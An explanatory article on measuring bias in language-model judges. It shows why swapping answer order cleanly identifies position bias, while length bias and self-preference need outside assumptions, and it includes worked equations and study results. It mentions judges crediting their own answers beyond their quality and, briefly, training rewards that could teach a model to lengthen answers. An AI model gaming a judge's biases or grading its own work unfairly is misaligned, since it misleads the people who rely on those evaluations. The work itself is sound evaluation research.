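# Why position bias in language-model judges can be measured cleanly, and length bias and self-preference cannot

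## Language-model judges, their biases, and what it means to identify one

A language-model judge is a large language model that grades answers written by other models or by itself. It receives a question with one or two answers and returns either a score or a choice of the better answer. Researchers adopted the practice, often called "LLM-as-a-judge", because much of what people ask of chatbots has no answer key. A program cannot check whether a travel blog post is engaging, for example, and human raters are slow and expensive. On the whole, language-model judges replace them reasonably well. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, compared OpenAI's GPT-4 with human raters, most of them graduate students. When both sides picked a winner, GPT-4 agreed with the humans in 85% of cases, while the humans agreed with one another in 81%.

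Judging takes two main forms. In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers, labelled A and B, and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer scoring, it receives one answer and scores it, for example from 1 to 10. For both forms, Zheng and colleagues told the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Their pairwise prompt also told it to ignore the order and length of the answers, but both still affected its judgments.

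Pairwise comparison requires many more judgments as models are added, since ten models make 45 possible pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Single scores require fewer judgments, but they can miss small differences between two good answers, and they may shift when somebody replaces the judge with a newer model. The order of two answers can affect only a pairwise comparison, but a bias toward long answers, or toward the judge's own, can distort single scores too.

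### Where the verdicts go

Judges' verdicts can be used to rank models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, uses judges in several of the evaluations behind its public Intelligence Index. One of these evaluations, a set of simulated office projects, makes up 15% of the index. For part of the grade, a judge compares two models' submissions for the same task and picks the one with the better analysis or the more professional presentation. The company then converts the wins and losses into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each of these verdicts comes from one judge in a panel of three, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The company says the panel is meant to reduce judges' bias toward submissions from their own model or model family.

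The other use of judges is in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and receives a numerical reward for each, and a judge can supply the rewards where no program can. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method. Each question comes with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first two criteria earns 0.8. In the paper's experiments, the model in training wrote eight answers to every question, and the algorithm reinforced those that scored well relative to the rest.

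That last detail affects which biases do damage. A bonus that the judge added equally to all eight answers would cancel out in the comparison, but one that grew with length could teach the model to write longer answers whether or not they were better. In the training that *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes, the Chinese company DeepSeek uses the same network to write answers and to judge them on tasks that simple programs cannot verify.

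### Three biases

Position bias is a change in the judge's verdict caused by the order of the answers. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan and rated whichever came first as more detailed.

Length bias is a preference for longer answers beyond what their content deserves. The same researchers took an answer that listed two steps of a biological process and inserted a reworded copy of both steps above the originals. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 both picked the padded version as more thorough.

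Self-preference is a judge's preference for its own answers beyond what their quality deserves. For example, a judge shows self-preference if it picks its own summary of an article over another model's summary that human readers consider equally good. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) uses nearly this definition, which includes human opinion of the answers' quality. Same-family preference is a related tendency to favour answers written by other models in the judge's family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) separates the two by never letting a judge score its own output.

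The grouping dates from 2023, when Zheng and colleagues named all three, calling them position bias, verbosity bias and self-enhancement bias. They demonstrated the first two but reached no conclusion on the third. Relative to human raters, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher, but both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. They thought a controlled experiment would be difficult because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. Later catalogues are longer (Ye, Wang and colleagues list twelve biases in *Justice or Prejudice?*, 2025), but these three have remained central to the literature.

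These biases persist. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, the judges on average favoured the answer shown first for every criterion and in every language. The results on length were more mixed. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than human raters did, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured them by 1.9 points less. The researchers could measure position bias from the judge's verdicts in both orders alone, but they needed human ratings to measure length bias, because how often a judge picks the longer answer does not show how often it should.

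### Estimand, confounder, identification

Statisticians have terms for this difference, which are easier to explain with an example from outside the field. Suppose a school wants to know how much private tutoring raises exam marks. The estimand, meaning the exact quantity the school wants to know, is the average difference between the mark a pupil gets with tutoring and the mark the same pupil would get without it. In the school's records, tutored pupils score eight points higher. But parents who pay for a tutor may also help more with homework. If so, help at home is a confounder, meaning that it varies with the suspected cause, tutoring, and also affects the outcome, so the eight-point gap combines the effects of both.

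Even with records of a million pupils, the school could measure the gap between the two groups very precisely but could not separate the effect of tutoring from everything that goes with it. A quantity is "identified" when the data and the design of the study fix its value, so that unlimited data would reveal it. The effect of tutoring is not identified here. The school could identify it by offering free tutoring by lottery, so that only chance separates the groups. Or it could make an assumption, for example that pupils with the same marks last year get the same help at home. The old records would then identify the effect, but the answer would be only as trustworthy as the assumption.

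For judges the usual bookkeeping device is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning wins and losses into scores. Each answer $i$ gets a score $\theta_i$, and the probability that answer $a$ beats answer $b$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_a - \theta_b)}}$$

The log-odds of a win equal the difference in scores. If $a$ has a score of 1.5 and $b$ a score of 0.5, the gap is 1, the odds are $e^1 \approx 2.7$ to 1, and $a$ should win about 73% of the time. Adding 10 to every score in the model leaves every gap, and so every probability, unchanged. No number of verdicts can therefore identify the absolute level of the scores, but this failure of identification is harmless because a ranking depends only on the gaps.

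How often a judge picks its own answers cannot show how much of that preference is bias and how much is real quality. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models the score that a judge gives its own answer as the answer's true quality plus a bonus for being its own. The log-odds that the judge picks itself are then $\delta + b$, where $\delta$ is the real gap in quality and $b$ is the bonus. If a judge picks its own answers 73% of the time, $\delta + b$ is about 1. Its answers may be a full point better with no bonus, or no better than the rival's with a bonus of one point. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) raises the same problem for judges that handle images as well as text, since a judge may rate its own text higher because the text is better.

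### When an effect is a bias

So far "bias" has meant two different things. A feature of an answer has an effect if changing the feature changes the judge's verdict. The effect is a bias only if the feature should not have counted, or should have counted less.

The order in which answers are shown does not affect their quality, so any effect of order on a judge's verdict is an error, whatever the topic and whoever reads the answers.

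Length bias cannot be measured as cleanly, because a longer answer may be longer for a good reason, such as covering an exception or explaining a step that the short one skips. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o-mini as a judge on LLMBar, a collection of answer pairs for which humans have marked the better answer. In one part of the collection, where the worse answer is deliberately attractive on the surface, the longer answer was better in only 13% of pairs, but the judge picked it in 40%. In another part, with ordinary pairs, the judge picked the longer answer 55% of the time and humans favoured it 56% of the time, so there was no excess to correct, even though the judge chose the longer answer more often than in the first part. In SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human ratings, humans also tended to rate longer summaries higher,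 so a judge that rewarded length there would often have been right.

A judge's own answer may also be the better one. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with checkable solutions and looked at cases where exactly one of the two answers was correct. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, when the largest Qwen model they tested picked its own answer, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. For a Llama model of similar size, the figure was about 95%. But when the same Qwen model had got the problem wrong and its rival had got it right, it still picked its own answer in 86% of cases. Such cases were few because the model was good at mathematics, so they barely lowered the first figure. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) divides a judge's preference for its own answers into "recognized merit" and "unearned credit".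 Only unearned credit is self-preference bias, but a count of how often a judge picks itself includes both.

Position bias can be measured cleanly because researchers can vary the order of two answers alone, and any effect of order on the verdict is an error. Swapping the answers alters no word of either, so if the verdict changes with the order, beyond the judge's ordinary run-to-run noise, quality cannot be the reason. In ordinary comparisons, length and authorship vary along with quality, so a judge's preference for longer answers or for its own is not always an error. Collecting more verdicts does not separate bias from quality. When Xu and colleagues increased the number of comparisons 26-fold, the extra verdicts added no information about how much of a judge's preference for elaborate answers was bias. Any figure for length bias or self-preference therefore depends on an outside assumption,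 perhaps that a panel of other models can identify the better answer, or that a rewrite changed only the length. Some of these assumptions are reasonable, and researchers can partly check them, but measuring position bias does not require them.

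## How swapping the order isolates position bias

Suppose a judge compares answers A and B many times, always with A first, and picks A in 80% of the runs. A may be the better answer, or the judge may favour whatever it reads first. To separate the two, researchers add one term to the Bradley–Terry model, a bonus $k$ for the answer in first place. With $g$ for the gap between A's score and B's, the log-odds that the first-shown answer wins are

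$$\text{A first: } \; g + k \qquad\qquad \text{B first: } \; -g + k$$

When B comes first, the gap changes sign because it now measures B's lead over A, but the bonus $k$ keeps its sign because it depends only on position. If $k$ is positive, the judge favours the first answer, and if it is negative, the judge favours the second.

Runs with A first are not enough to determine $k$. If A wins 80% of them, the log-odds are $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386$, so $g + k = 1.386$. This could mean that A leads by 1.386 and the judge has no position bias, that the two answers are equal and the bonus is 1.386, or that A is worse by 0.5 and the bonus is 1.886. More runs in the same order would not separate $g$ from $k$.

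Now the researcher swaps the answers. B, in first place, wins 45% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of $\ln(0.45/0.55) = -0.201$. Adding the two equations removes $g$, and subtracting one from the other removes $k$:

$$k = \frac{1.386 + (-0.201)}{2} \approx 0.59 \qquad\qquad g = \frac{1.386 - (-0.201)}{2} \approx 0.79$$

This judge would pick the first of two equally strong answers about 64% of the time. Without the bonus for being first, A would beat B about 69% of the time.

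A simpler calculation needs no model. The answer shown first won 80% of the time in one order and 45% in the other, an average of 62.5%. If order had no effect, A would win equally often in either place and the average would be 50%, so the excess is 12.5 percentage points. The 62.5% average is slightly below the 64% for equal answers because the same bonus changes a probability less when one answer is already ahead.

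The percentage is easier to explain, while $k$ is easier to add to a model that already includes scores for many answers. A single pair gives two equations with two unknowns, so the model always fits. Researchers assume that the bonus is the same for every pair, whatever the gap in quality, only when they fit one $k$ to many pairs.

### Why no quality label is needed

Calculating $k$ doesn't require knowing which answer is better. Both queries contain the same two texts, so any effect of the texts themselves on the judge, whether from accuracy, length, style or authorship, enters one equation with a plus sign and the other with a minus sign. Adding the equations cancels it.

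The researcher also decides the order, so as long as every pair appears in both orders, there is no confounder like help at home in the tutoring example.

The gap $g$ is the difference in the answers' apparent quality, meaning how strong each answer appears from the judge's verdicts. It combines real quality with any length bias or self-preference. Swapping the order keeps all of these out of the estimate of $k$, but it does not separate them from each other.

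*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for a model that also allows ties, and tests it on 1,000 simulated comparisons with preset biases. With both orders, the method estimated the position coefficient at 0.01 for a judge built without bias and at 1.40 for one built to favour the first position. With only one order, the estimate remained markedly wrong.

A design that needs half as many judgments shows each pair only once and picks the order at random. Differences in quality then cancel on average over many pairs rather than within each pair, so the estimate is noisier. Researchers have to avoid an order that follows a rule. If a benchmark always puts the newer model's answer first, a high win rate for the first position may only mean that the newer model is better.

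### Order effects before language models

Statisticians dealt with order effects decades earlier, partly through work on food testing. Ralph Bradley, after whom the Bradley–Terry model is partly named, came to paired comparisons through tests in which people compare samples by taste, smell or colour. People tire quickly in such tests, so it helps to give them only two samples at a time. In his 1982 review of the field, *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley mentions several methods that allow for order, the earliest published by Scheffé in 1952.

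The form that matches the equations above comes from Davidson and Beaver in 1977. They give each item a strength $\pi$, which in the notation used here is $e^{\theta}$, and multiply the strength of whichever item comes first by a constant $\gamma$:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b \mid a \text{ first}) = \frac{\gamma\,\pi_a}{\gamma\,\pi_a + \pi_b}$$

The log-odds are then $\theta_a - \theta_b + \ln\gamma$, so $k$ is $\ln\gamma$. In the worked example $\gamma$ is about 1.8, so appearing first helped A as much as an 80% increase in its strength would have. Other models added the order effect instead of multiplying by it. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) gives one reason to prefer Davidson and Beaver's version, which is that the size of the order effect does not depend on how strong the items are.

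Researchers have long used the swap with human judges too. The published version of the bpcs paper reanalyses an experiment in which people looked at two images and chose the one that seemed to show more moisture. Each participant saw every pair twice, once in each left-right arrangement.

The same term measures home advantage in sport. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) writes the log-odds of a home win as the difference in the teams' merit plus a constant, which is the first equation of this section in different notation. In chess, the constant measures the advantage of playing White. These advantages are part of the contest, since a home crowd may help a team play better and White moves first. Position bias is different because an answer's text stays the same wherever it appears in the prompt.

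*Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) criticises the usual models for keeping the advantage constant at every level of player strength. Using a single $k$ for a judge requires a similar assumption.

Position bias in language-model judges has been well known since 2023. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) credits a paper from that period, Wang and colleagues' *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, with showing that the order of the answers can change how models rank.

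### Telling position bias from random inconsistency

A judge can also change its verdict by chance. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature 1, GPT-4o-mini changed 8% of its verdicts in a test by Xu and colleagues. If a researcher asks only once in each order and the verdicts disagree, chance may have caused the disagreement instead of the swap.

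In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni and colleagues work out how many reversals chance alone could produce. Suppose that order has no effect and that the judge picks its preferred answer with probability $p$ each time, independently. It reverses itself if it picks the preferred answer and then the other one, or the other way round:

$$R_{\text{noise}} = p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

A judge that picks its preferred answer with probability $p = 0.9$ reverses itself on 18% of pairs. The reversal rate peaks at 50%, when $p = 0.5$. Some pairs are harder than others, so $p$ will vary, but the rate for each pair is at most 50%, so the average is too.

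Now suppose that the judge ignores the answers and picks first place with probability $q$. After a swap, picking the same place twice means picking two different answers, so the rate is

$$R_{\text{position}} = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

If a judge ignores the content of two answers and picks the first one shown with probability $q$, independently each time, swapping their order reverses its verdict with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. This probability is never below 50%. It is 82% when $q$ is 0.9 and 100% when the judge always picks the same place. Independent noise alone cannot produce a reversal rate well above 50%.

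Awuni and colleagues had four judges, one each from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families, compare 1,164 pairs of answers in both orders. Overall, 55.4% of the pairs reversed. Gemma reversed on 78.8% of them, Yi on 53.4%, Llama on 47.3% and Qwen on 42.1%. Gemma is far over the 50% limit. If it followed position alone, it would have to pick the first answer about 88% of the time to reach that rate. Without Gemma, the average falls to 47.6%. Yi's rate is weaker evidence of position bias. It is a little over two standard errors above 50% if the pairs are treated as independent, but they are not quite independent because every question supplied six of them.

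The reversal rates alone don't show whether Llama and Qwen have position bias. A judge with no position bias would reverse on 42% of pairs if it picked its preferred answer 70% of the time. A perfectly repeatable judge would also reverse on 42% of pairs if it followed the content on 58% and picked the first answer on the rest. In the worked example, the judge clearly favours the first answer, but its expected reversal rate is 47%, below the limit.

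When a judge reverses its verdict after a swap, it has chosen either the answer shown first both times or the answer shown second both times. Under pure noise, these two kinds of reversal are equally common, so the answer shown first wins half of all verdicts. With position bias, one kind is more common than the other.

In the worked example, the judge chooses the first-shown answer in both orders 36% of the time and the second-shown answer in both orders 11% of the time.

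The same check can be run on the four judges together. They chose the first-shown answer in 77.8% of their verdicts. That requires reversals favoring the first-shown answer to outnumber reversals favoring the second by about 56% of all pairs. Only 55.4% of pairs reversed at all, so nearly every reversal favored the first-shown answer, and ties account for the small mismatch. Llama's and Qwen's reversals were therefore probably position effects too, although their reversal rates could not show this.

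Another check is to repeat the query in the same order. Shaik and colleagues did this with three Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B, all set to always choose the most likely next word. On 100 pairs, repeating the query changed no verdicts for any judge, while swapping the order changed between 19 and 47, depending on the judge. So run-to-run noise explains none of the reversals.

The comparison still works for a judge that varies from run to run. Let $p_1$ be the probability that A wins when it comes first and $p_2$ the probability that it wins when it comes second. Two runs in different orders disagree more often than two runs in the same order, averaged over both orders, by exactly $(p_1 - p_2)^2$. In the worked example, A wins 80% of the time in first place and 55% in second. Runs in the same order disagree 40.75% of the time and runs in different orders 47%, a difference of 6.25 percentage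 points, or $0.25^2$. Most of this judge's reversals are noise, even though the order shifts A's chance of winning by 25 percentage points.

Repeated runs used to measure noise have to keep the order fixed. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran two OpenAI judges 50 times on each of 29 questions, and an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority. But the order was random in each run, so that figure can include position effects as well as noise.

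If a judge can also declare a draw, and a change from a win to a draw counts as inconsistent, the limit changes, and pure noise can produce disagreement on up to two thirds of pairs. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, counted inconsistencies this way on 1,120 pairs. Llama3-8B was inconsistent on 76.2%, which is too many for noise alone. They also attributed the rates for a small Qwen3 model (44.4%) and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite (25.3%) to position bias, but supporting that would take a repeat test or a count by direction.

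### Estimates for named judges

Xu and colleagues estimated $k$ for fifteen judges. They built pools of 30 short answers to a request for an overview of the Moon, mixing true and false statements. They then asked each judge to compare every pair of answers in both orders, which took 870 queries per pool. The third column below uses each judge's $k$ to show how often the answer presented first would win if both answers were equally strong.

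| Judge | $k$ | First place wins | Pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-chat | −2.40 | 8% | 5 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | −1.30 | 21% | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.84 | 30% | 5 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | −0.31 | 42% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | −0.08 | 48% | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | +0.01 | 50% | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.05 | 51% | 3 |
| Phi-4 | +0.32 | 58% | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.35 | 59% | 10 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.95 | 72% | 3 |
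| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | +1.08 | 75% | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | +1.18 | 76% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +1.36 | 80% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.42 | 81% | 3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | +1.74 | 85% | 5 |

Eight of the judges clearly favour the first position, four favour the second, and three are close to neutral. Models from the same company can differ as much as models from different companies, as the DeepSeek rows show. Averaging the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini-2.5-flash-lite would show almost no position bias, although both are considerably biased, in opposite directions.

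Better judges don't always have less position bias. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 both found all five of the best answers in every pool, despite large position-bias coefficients. Each answer appeared first as often as second, so the position bonus largely evened out in the ranking. It could still have decided a single comparison between two close answers.

The exact sizes are somewhat uncertain because Gemini-2.5-pro and Claude Opus 4.8 each judged only one pool, and the method pulls all coefficients slightly toward zero. The researchers ran each query only once, so the percentages describe how verdicts vary across pairs rather than across repeated runs.

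Zhang, Meng and colleagues studied three of the same judges on pairs of summaries from SummEval. They report how often each judge picked the same place in both orders, and those counts lead to $k$ by a short route. For any pair, the odds of a first-place win are $e^{g+k}$ in one order and $e^{-g+k}$ in the other. Multiplying them gives the chance that first place wins twice, relative to the chance that second place wins twice. The gap cancels and leaves $e^{2k}$, whatever the quality of the answers. If $n_1$ pairs went to first place in both orders and $n_2$ to second place in both, then

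$$k \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{n_1}{n_2}$$

The table compares this shortcut with the paper's full model. The model adds its coefficient to one answer and subtracts it from the other, so the figures here are twice the published ones.

| Judge | First place twice | Second place twice | $k$ from counts | $k$ from full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | −1.16 | −1.14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | −0.29 | −0.22 |
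| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | −3.34 | −4.70 |

For GPT-4o-mini, the two methods agree closely, and the result has the same sign as in Xu and colleagues' study and a similar size. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the researchers' own interval includes zero, although an unbiased judge would produce a split as uneven as 38 to 68 only about once in 200 tries if the pairs were independent. A small $k$ also does not mean that order is harmless. This judge picked the same position in both orders on 106 pairs, and its $k$ is small partly because some of those choices favored the first position and others the second.

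Yagubyan reports the opposite direction for GPT-4o-mini. Answer A, described as the answer shown first, won most runs on 21 of 29 questions. This result is hard to interpret because "A" could mean a place in the prompt or a particular answer. On half of the questions, at least 96% of the runs had the same outcome, even though the order was random. The judge therefore picked the same place almost every time on those questions if "A" meant a place. If it meant a particular answer, its 21 wins may only reflect quality. The two studies that recorded both orders are better evidence.

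Claude Haiku 4.5 showed very different position bias in the two studies. It was almost neutral between answers about the Moon, but when comparing summaries it chose whichever came second in both orders on 794 pairs, and whichever came first in both orders on only one. The instructions and temperature also differed. Xu and colleagues required a single letter, A or B, and left Claude models at their default temperature, while Zhang, Meng and colleagues allowed ties and set the temperature to zero. Neither study tested which of these differences mattered. A position coefficient therefore describes a judge with a particular prompt on a particular task, and anyone who wants to correct for it should estimate it on their own comparisons.

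## What order swapping cannot show

Swapping the order of two answers measures the average effect of order on the pairs tested. That effect can differ on other pairs, even with the same prompt. Shaik and colleagues used one prompt on two collections of answer pairs, and Qwen3-8B reversed 37% of its verdicts on JudgeBench and 17% on MT-Bench. Claude Haiku 4.5's results also differed between two studies, but those studies used different prompts.

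The direction of the effect can change too. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) collected more than 150,000 verdicts from 15 judges on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a set of software-design tasks. They scored direction from −1, for a judge that always picks the first answer, to 1, for one that always picks the second. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.01 on MT-Bench and 0.22 on DevBench. Llama-4-Scout, which they tested in addition to the 15, kept its verdict after a swap in 79% of comparisons on MT-Bench but only 12% on DevBench, where it strongly favoured the second answer. The two benchmarks use different prompts, so the tasks may not explain the whole difference.

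Opposite order effects can also cancel in the average, as they partly did for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In *PRIMEAPE*, Qwen3-32B had an average position score of −0.01 on a similar scale, but it changed 32% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped. It chose whichever answer came first in both orders on 4.9% of comparisons and whichever came second on 5.7%, and these effects nearly cancel. Most of its other changes were between a win and a tie. The researchers asked only once in each order, so some changes may be noise.

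Noise is a smaller concern in *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which reports tests of one model on pairs of statements from two political science studies. Repeating identical requests gave the same winner 98.6% of the time. Swapping the order reversed 8.8% of verdicts in one study and 8.5% in the other. Despite these similar rates, the model leaned toward the later statement in the first study and showed almost no average lean in the other.

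### Close pairs reverse more often

In the 15-judge study, the quality gap between the two answers influenced reversals more than anything except the judge itself. Shi and colleagues compared each model's answers with those of a fixed opponent and measured the gap by how far the model's win rate was from 50%. The wider the gap, the more often the judges kept their verdicts after a swap. The length of the answers hardly affected reversals. Removing the quality gap from the statistical model of the MT-Bench results increased the unexplained variation by 25%, while removing length increased it by less than 0.1%. These results concern only whether length makes a judge more sensitive to order, and a judge could still prefer longer answers in both orders.

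Part of the link between reversals and the quality gap is arithmetic, because the researchers calculated the gap from the same verdicts. They counted each reversal as a tie, worth half a win to each side, which pulls the win rate toward 50%. If the verdicts reverse on half of a model's pairs, its win rate must be between 25% and 75%. If a model has a 90% win rate, the verdicts can have reversed on at most 20% of its pairs, whatever caused the reversals.

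We still have good reason to expect a real link, even if a judge's position bonus $k$ never changes. The bonus adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, but the curve that turns log-odds into probabilities is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. The table uses the bonus of 0.59 from the earlier worked example and varies only the gap $g$ between answers A and B.

| Gap $g$ | A wins when shown first | A wins when shown second | Verdicts that reverse |
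|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 36% | 54% |
| 0.79 | 80% | 55% | 47% |
| 2 | 93% | 80% | 24% |
| 4 | 99% | 97% | 4% |

The last column assumes one independent run in each order, so it includes chance reversals. By contrast, a judge that always picks the answer with the higher score, bonus included, reverses on every pair whose gap is smaller than the bonus and on no others.

A reversal rate therefore depends on the pairs as well as the judge. Two teams could test the same judge, with the same $k$, and report 47% and 4% because one team chose closer pairs. To find out whether $k$ changes with the quality gap, researchers would have to estimate it separately for close and lopsided pairs, preferably using a measure of quality that doesn't come from the judge.

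Graded verdicts have a similar problem. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) uses a scale from +2, for "A much better", to −2, for "B much better", where A is whichever answer comes first. It measures position bias as the average of the verdicts in the two orders, and warns that this can go wrong near the ends of the scale. Suppose a judge prefers one answer by 2 points and adds 1 point for whichever answer comes first. When its preferred answer comes first, the total is 3, but the judge can only answer +2. When that answer comes second, the judge answers −1. The average is 0.5, half the real bonus.

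Very similar answers can produce many reversals even in strong models. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted the same advertisement at different places in the same chatbot answer and asked eight judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to compare the versions. On average, 31% of verdicts did not match after the order was swapped, and the rate was 24% even for the most stable judge. This result fits the curve but does not test it, because the study included no pairs in which one answer was clearly better and did not repeat queries in the same order.

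### When order interacts with content

In the simple model, the answer shown first gets the same bonus whatever the answers contain. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, found signs that this assumption can fail. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash compared two identical plain answers, they declared a tie every time, in 1,200 and 400 comparisons respectively. But when one of two otherwise equivalent answers carried source titles and other citation-like material, the order affected the verdicts. The paper gives the size of this effect only for GPT-5.5, whose rate of choosing the answer with this material differed by 2.7 percentage points between the two orders. GPT-5.5 did not take the identical-answer test.

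The researchers conclude that the order effect depends on the citations. The first test may instead have been too easy. A judge that is allowed to declare ties can detect that two texts are identical and declare a tie, so its position bias doesn't appear. A better comparison would use pairs of plain answers that are equally good but worded differently.

If citations do count for more in one place than in the other, a swap alone cannot tell this apart from an ordinary position bonus. Let $c_1$ be the bonus for citations in the first answer and $c_2$ the bonus for citations in the second. If only A has citations, the log-odds that the first-shown answer wins are

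$$\text{A first: } \; g + c_1 + k \qquad\qquad \text{B first: } \; -g - c_2 + k$$

Adding these and halving the result gives $k + (c_1 - c_2)/2$. A judge with no general preference for either place ($k = 0$) would appear to have a position bonus of 0.3 if citations were worth 1 in first place and 0.4 in second. The swap correctly measures how much order matters for this pair. To learn why order matters, researchers also need pairs without citations.

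Order can affect a judge without changing its verdict. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) asked models to choose the sounder of two descriptions of a machine-learning experiment, one of which contained a deliberate flaw. Several models reported less confidence and reasoned at greater length when the sound description came second, even on pairs they judged correctly in both orders.

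### The cost of scoring reversals as ties

A common rule is to ask the judge in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts disagree. Zheng and colleagues used it in 2023, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends it. The rule stops a judge that chooses only by position from favouring either answer, but it can also record a tie when the judge has a real preference.

Suppose two judges both pick whichever answer comes first, so order swapping scores each as a tie. The first judge ignores the content, so a tie is correct. The second slightly prefers answer A, by 0.4 in log-odds, but adds a larger bonus of 1 to whichever answer comes first. It gives A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first (log-odds of 1.4) and gives B a 65% chance when B comes first (log-odds of 0.6). Half the difference between these log-odds is 0.4, the judge's original preference, so without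 position bias it would give A about a 60% chance. Researchers who want to recover this preference have to record the judge's probabilities, because the two verdicts alone don't contain it.

The rule does less harm to an overall win rate. In the earlier worked example, with one run in each order, A wins both runs 44% of the time and the verdicts disagree 47% of the time. Counting each disagreement as half a win gives A a win rate of 67.5%, the average of its 80% in first place and 55% in second. But it is a mistake to read the ties as evidence that the answers are equally good. Recording only "tie" also omits which place won, which researchers need to know to estimate $k$.

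The experiment with flawed research designs suggests how often such ties can hide real judgment. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the sound design in about 66% of its individual verdicts but in both orders on only 43% of pairs, so it was right in exactly one order on about 46% of pairs. Order swapping would turn all of these into ties. Ebadian and colleagues had another model read Opus's explanations for its correct verdicts on those pairs, and 92% of the explanations identified the planted flaw. The figure for the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 was 76%.

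These percentages probably overstate how well the models understood the flaws. The typical edit changed only 2% of the text, so a model explaining its choice had little else to discuss. The researchers also removed pairs that some models had solved in both orders, which makes reversals more common than in an unfiltered collection. Still, we would not expect a model that followed position alone to find the flaw so often.

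Judges can also miss real differences by declaring ties themselves. Zhao and colleagues had two people compare 100 pairs in which one answer left out a necessary step of its supporting evidence, and both preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. With a plain prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the complete answer every time. When the researchers told it to put correctness first and ignore citation formatting and polish, it picked the complete answer in only 71.5% of comparisons and declared a tie in the rest, although the prompt still allowed it to use completeness as a tiebreaker.

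### Keeping only the consistent pairs

Some researchers drop reversed pairs instead. This selects pairs by the outcome of the experiment and exaggerates the judge's preferences. For one pair, multiplying the odds of an A win in the two orders gives

$$\frac{P(\text{A wins both})}{P(\text{B wins both})} = e^{g+k} \times e^{g-k} = e^{2g}$$

Counting only the consistent results cancels the position bonus but doubles the gap between A and B. In the worked example, A wins both orders 44% of the time and B wins both 9% of the time, so A wins 83% of the consistent results. Without position bias, A would win 69% of single comparisons.

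The filter also removes close pairs, which makes the judge look more accurate. On JudgeBench, where the correct choice is known, the four judges that Shaik and colleagues tested were right on 60–69% of the pairs where their verdict stayed the same after the swap. On pairs where it reversed, their original verdict was right 47–51% of the time. A judge that reverses is right in one of the two orders, so its average over both has to be 50%. The filter would remove 269 of 534 pairs for Qwen3-1.7B but 168 for Qwen3-4B, so comparing the two judges would mean scoring them on different pairs.

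The surviving pairs tend to be those with a large gap in apparent quality, which can arise because one answer is much better or because the judge strongly favours its length or author. This also affects studies of same-family preference that keep only consistent pairs.

### Why the order has to be assigned

When researchers do not choose the order, position can be as hard to separate from quality as length is. For example, people click on results near the top of a search page partly because they look there first and partly because the search engine puts the most relevant results there. An ordinary record of clicks does not show how much each reason contributes.

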